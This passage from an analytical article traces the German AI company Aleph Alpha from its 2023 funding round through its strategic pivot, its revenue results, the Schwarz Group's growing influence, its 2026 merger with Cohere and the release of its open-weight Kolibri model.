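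For the same reason, the accounts do not show how much of the 60 million euros in orders the investors have placed. Aleph Alpha's revenue for 2024 and 2025 totaled 72.5 million euros, so the investors could have used up their whole commitment by then, or hardly any of it. The investors do not seem to have paid far ahead. Advance payments from customers generally appear on a German balance sheet as deferred income until the company delivers, and that item was only 5.2 million euros at the end of 2024 and 6 million a year later.

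## What the deal did for German ambitions in large language models

The half billion drew so much scrutiny partly because politicians had placed their hopes in it. Habeck stood next to Andrulis when Aleph Alpha announced the round. Bergen reported that after ChatGPT launched, Andrulis met Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently and appeared with Habeck to stress the importance of "AI made in Europe". Handelsblatt made Andrulis, whose company had around 60 employees, its cover story, under a headline saying that all of Europe should hope for his success.

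Ludwig Ensthaler of 468 Capital, Aleph Alpha's first investor, wondered whether the cover was a joke. He was impressed by the company's progress but did not think it had earned that kind of coverage. He said that Germany had suddenly become interested in AI and that the attention "needed a target".

In 2023 many people saw the deal as creating a national champion, a German company whose models would compete with the best American ones. Sceptics think the deal was too small and the company too tied to Germany for that. A more modest view is that the deal funded a supplier of sovereign AI that is useful even if it doesn't rival OpenAI.

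### The change of course in 2024

Aleph Alpha gave up its role as Germany's champion in large language models less than ten months after the funding announcement. In late August 2024 it launched PhariaAI, which it called an "operating system for generative AI". Companies and public authorities use this software to build and run AI applications on models from Aleph Alpha or its competitors. Aleph Alpha also announced two new models, but they had only 7 billion parameters each, compared with 405 billion in a model Meta had published a month earlier. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

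Aleph Alpha still planned to develop language models, but they were no longer the centre of its business, and it had stopped trying to outperform OpenAI or Meta. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," Andrulis told Bergen. He blamed the field's consolidation around a few rich companies and the expensive contest for computing power that followed.

The government of Baden-Württemberg, Aleph Alpha's home state, was an early user of the new product. Its employees were to use the software to manage files, search documents and write emails. One part of the system ran on Aleph Alpha's model and another on a model from Mistral, its French competitor.

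People close to the company gave less flattering reasons for the change, describing slow decisions and a leadership that, around the time of the round, was debating whether to launch a chatbot, expand abroad or accept the American chipmaker Intel as an investor. Some said investors had considered replacing Andrulis before deciding to hire a chief operating officer. Retterath, the board's chair, denied that the directors had considered it. Thomas Odenwald, who left after four months as a vice president, thought many German businesses were poor at taking risks and deciding quickly. Andrulis conceded that he would have liked to move faster.

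Both explanations are probably true, but a lack of cash was not the immediate problem. Aleph Alpha still had most of the new shareholders' money in the bank at the end of 2024, months after it had stopped competing to build large language models. The laboratory had separate funding for its research, so the company's bank balance does not reflect everything spent on models. Aleph Alpha seems to have stopped because it concluded that its money was too little to compete with what its rivals could spend.

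Luminous had also done little for other German developers. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open language models are, had considered listing it, but Dingemanse (2025) wrote that the index's team could not locate the model itself. This is not surprising, since Aleph Alpha sold Luminous commercially, but it meant outsiders could not study the model or build on it freely, as they could with Meta's.

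### Was it too small and too domestic?

Mistral is the obvious comparison because it also markets itself on European independence and raised 385 million euros a month after Aleph Alpha's announcement. Aleph Alpha announced a larger total, but Mistral had far more investor money that it could spend as it chose.

The gap between Mistral and Aleph Alpha then grew much wider. Mistral released several new models and reached a valuation of 6 billion dollars by June 2024, while Aleph Alpha's model had no notable updates. In September 2026 Mistral announced another 3 billion euros in funding at a post-money valuation of 21 billion, according to Riehl (2026), in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*. That round was 27 times the equity in Aleph Alpha's Series B. Aleph Alpha sold only about 4 million euros' worth of new shares in 2025.

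The deal was too small, as sceptics argued, but its size explains only part of what followed. Mistral also started with far less money than OpenAI, yet it kept releasing models and finding investors to fund the next ones.

The charge that Aleph Alpha focused too much on Germany is better supported. Andrulis said in 2024 that the company had 30 to 40 customers and did 90 to 95 percent of its business in Germany. Two former employees told Bergen that he had concentrated on German companies and agencies despite an internal push to expand abroad. The market research firm IDC expected the German-speaking countries to account for less than a third of Europe's spending on computing and software by 2026, so this strategy left most of the European market to others.

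Aleph Alpha turned down Intel's offer to focus mainly on domestic investors, according to people familiar with the plans. Andrulis would not discuss the offer, but said the company had chosen backers who did not impose "strategic limitations". Its choice of backers still constrained it in other ways. German industrial groups had promised orders, and Andrulis said of expansion abroad that "we cannot disappoint our German partners".

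Ensthaler defended the focus on Germany. Companies that want to use AI there have to meet particular requirements on data privacy and regulation, and he considered Aleph Alpha "best positioned" to help them. This is a good reason to start in Germany but a weaker one to stay there, since Mistral had got its model into the administration of Aleph Alpha's home state.

### Results against plan

If the round mainly paid for a supplier, sales are a fairer test than the quality of its models. The plans below and the 2023 revenue come from documents that Bloomberg saw. The other results come from the group accounts that Aleph Alpha filed.

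| Year | Planned revenue (million euros) | Actual revenue (million euros) | Net loss (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.9 | under 1 | not in the 2025 filing |
| 2024 | 20 | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 70 | 41.5 | 34.1 |

Aleph Alpha beat its 2024 revenue target by more than half but missed its 2025 target by about 40 percent. Over the two years, it took in 72.5 million euros against a planned 90 million. This is respectable for a company that had sold almost nothing in 2023, but growth slowed to 34 percent in 2025, when the plan required revenue to more than double.

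The small loss in 2024 made the business look healthier than it was, because that year's result included 9.5 million euros of "other operating income" and 3.8 million of interest, presumably earned on the investors' cash. Without these two items, the loss would have been about 15 million. In 2025, other operating income fell to 0.4 million. Staff costs rose from 13 to 32 million euros, apparently because the company had hired for sales that did not come, and total operating costs grew by 70 percent, twice as fast as revenue.

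It is not known how much of the revenue came from the Schwarz companies or the other investors. If they had placed all their promised orders in 2024 and 2025, all other customers together would have paid only 12.5 million euros.

It seems likely that investors accounted for a substantial share of Aleph Alpha's revenue, since it rose more than thirtyfold in the first year after they had promised to buy from the company. But Aleph Alpha also had public contracts, including with Baden-Württemberg and later the federal digital ministry. The split between investors and other customers matters because an order from a shareholder is weaker evidence of demand than one from a customer who could just as easily have chosen Mistral.

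### The Schwarz Group's growing role

The Schwarz Group became more involved as the original ambitions faded. In January 2025 Aleph Alpha presented a new model architecture in Davos, in collaboration with Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD. It addressed a weakness in how most language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. As Aleph Alpha (2025) explained, text that differs a lot from the training data does not split efficiently, which makes it hard to teach a finished model a new language or a specialist vocabulary.

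The laboratory's solution reads and writes individual characters but does most of its processing on whole words. The research was serious and suited customers with unusual terminology, but the laboratory also applied it to a foreign model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Aleph Alpha's model card for *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft* describes a family of three models that kept Llama's core and replaced its tokenizer, the part that splits the text.

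Reto Spoerri, who had run Lidl's online business, joined Andrulis as co-chief executive in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. By October Andrulis had to give up the post, less than two years after the Handelsblatt cover. The company offered him a seat on its advisory board, and Ilhan Scheer, previously its chief growth officer, became the other co-chief executive. Early in 2026 Aleph Alpha cut around 50 jobs, and Andrulis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ, "I'm out." NZZ reported that he had been pushed out. Andrulis declined to comment on the Schwarz Group's influence.

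The Decoder wrote that the group already held around 20 percent of Aleph Alpha during these changes. WirtschaftsWoche's figures for January 2026 suggest that it reached 20 percent only by buying Bosch's shares. If so, the group gained its influence over personnel while owning about a seventh of the company. Its veto rights, its value as a customer and the Schwarz foundation's research money probably helped.

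### The merger with Cohere

On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in Berlin that they planned to merge. The Canadian and German digital ministers attended. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reported that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent, and called the deal an acquisition in substance. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere had "agreed to buy" its German competitor. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told them, "We are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere."

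Handelsblatt put the value of the combined company at around 20 billion dollars. A tenth of that is 2 billion dollars, or roughly 1.7 billion euros. Aleph Alpha was probably worth about half a billion euros after the Series B, so on paper the 2023 investors more than tripled their money. The Next Web's 2023 valuation of 2.7 billion euros would mean they lost money, but a figure that high makes sense only if the entire headline sum bought shares.

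The terms of the exchange are also unclear. The Decoder, citing CNBC, wrote that Aleph Alpha's shareholders would get one Cohere share for every nine of their own. This is probably a garbled version of the 90 to 10 split. Aleph Alpha has about 58,000 euros of nominal capital. If each share has a nominal value of one euro, its owners would receive about 6,400 Cohere shares, which would each have to be worth more than 300,000 dollars to total 2 billion.

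The Schwarz Group promised Cohere 500 million euros of "structured financing" as lead investor in its next funding round, the Series E. That is more than the whole Aleph Alpha package of 2023. Schwarz Digits' release *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) did not explain the structure, so it is unclear how much of the money will buy ordinary shares. It described STACKIT, the group's cloud service, as the "technical backbone" of the alliance.

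On 16 September, Cohere announced that it had signed the final agreement. The merged company will keep the Cohere name, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, more than 1,000 employees and a research centre in Heidelberg. Scheer is to become its chief operating officer and Weinbach, Aleph Alpha's co-founder, its chief research officer. The merger still needed final regulatory approvals then, and Riehl reported that the companies expected to close it by the end of the year. It is unclear whether regulators had approved it by early December 2026.

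Supporters see the merger as the way to create a stronger sovereign supplier. Fortune (2026) grouped it with efforts by countries such as Japan, South Korea and Israel to build alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called it "a strong signal for the country as an AI hub", according to MLex's *Cohere-Aleph Alpha merger ‘strong signal for Germany as an AI hub’* (2026). According to heise online's *A political marriage?*, Handelsblatt had reported before the announcement that the federal government actively backed the deal and wanted to become a key customer.

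That promise of business may be worth more than the minister's praise. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* that Aleph Alpha had good contacts in German government but weak growth, while Cohere had a wider range of models and 2025 revenue of $240 million. That was about five times Aleph Alpha's revenue. A source familiar with the plans told reporters that Aleph Alpha's contracts with the digital ministry and Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction for Cohere.

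Critics see the end of an independent German developer. The Decoder argued that selling Germany's best-known AI company to a Canadian one exposed Europe's dependence, which it blamed partly on governments acting years too late. The Next Web asked whether a company with Canadian owners and leaders can count as European sovereign AI.

The first part of Cohere's Series E, which closed on 29 October, gave the critics another argument, because Canada is becoming a large shareholder while Germany has offered to be a customer. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Frontier fatalism’* that the Canadian government would invest up to 1.14 billion dollars, about twice the Schwarz commitment. Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada, according to Prime Minister Mark Carney, and to spend about 1.2 billion dollars on computing infrastructure there by 2030.

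The Schwarz Group will not control Cohere either. Bloomberg valued Cohere at 20.5 billion dollars before the new investment, and the full round could raise 5 billion. If that valuation includes Aleph Alpha and all of the group's 500 million euros goes into ordinary shares, the group will own roughly 4 percent. It will have a language-model partner for its cloud, which is much of what it wanted in 2023, but far less influence over Cohere than it had over Aleph Alpha.

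How much this matters depends on whether Germany wants control over its data or over future models. A ministry that runs Cohere's software on its own servers or on STACKIT keeps its data under German control, whoever owns the developer. Ownership matters more for future models, because the owner decides what to build, where to build it and on what terms to sell it. German influence over those decisions will depend largely on the strength of the "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" that Cohere (2026) promised in its release on the signing.

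Aleph Alpha holds the exclusive right to commercialise what the grant-funded laboratory in Heilbronn develops. Unless the parties have changed that licence, the merger means that a German foundation will be paying for research that a Canadian-led company sells.

Germany is losing an independent developer, as the critics say, but Aleph Alpha was no longer a rival to OpenAI. It had stopped competing with the leading laboratories a year and a half before the merger announcement.

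### Kolibri

Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, its most substantial model in years, on 3 October 2026, less than three weeks after signing the merger agreement. The model works in German and English and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Kumar (2026) reports in *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*, a summary of the technical report, that the company trained the model from scratch in Germany and Finland on about 24 trillion tokens, more than a fifth of them German.

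Kolibri has 78 billion parameters but uses about 3.5 billion for each token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into many small networks. Each layer of Kolibri has 384 of them, and a router picks six for each token, in addition to one that processes every token. The model therefore needs little computation for its size, although the operator needs enough memory to hold all of it.

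Kolibri was a modest project by the standards of the largest laboratories. Its training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, according to a common rule of thumb that counts six operations per active parameter per token. That is a twentieth of the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

In Aleph Alpha's own evaluation, Kolibri beat every model of its size that the company compared it with, in both languages. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) judged that the model was not the best-performing open-weight reasoning model, and that its advantages were its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency. A German authority or car-parts maker might want those strengths in a supplier.

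Kolibri is less purely European than the word "sovereign" suggests. According to Kumar, Aleph Alpha used a Google model to rephrase English training texts, a Mistral model to rephrase German ones, and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to label data for its quality filters. Using these models does not give a foreign company control over the finished model.

Kolibri's licence may matter more than its test scores. Aleph Alpha's laboratory had allowed only non-commercial use of its earlier models, but Kolibri's weights are under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits commercial use. German companies and authorities can therefore run and adapt this version without paying Aleph Alpha, and they can keep doing so whatever Cohere decides.

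A German consortium has also released such a model, Soofi S, which is open, trained mainly on English and German text, and intended for industry. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* reported that Soofi S led open models of its size in German. This claim comes from the developers' side, as do Aleph Alpha's results for Kolibri, and the two claims do not settle which model is better. If the merger closes, Cohere, with Weinbach in charge of its research, will decide on any successor to Kolibri.
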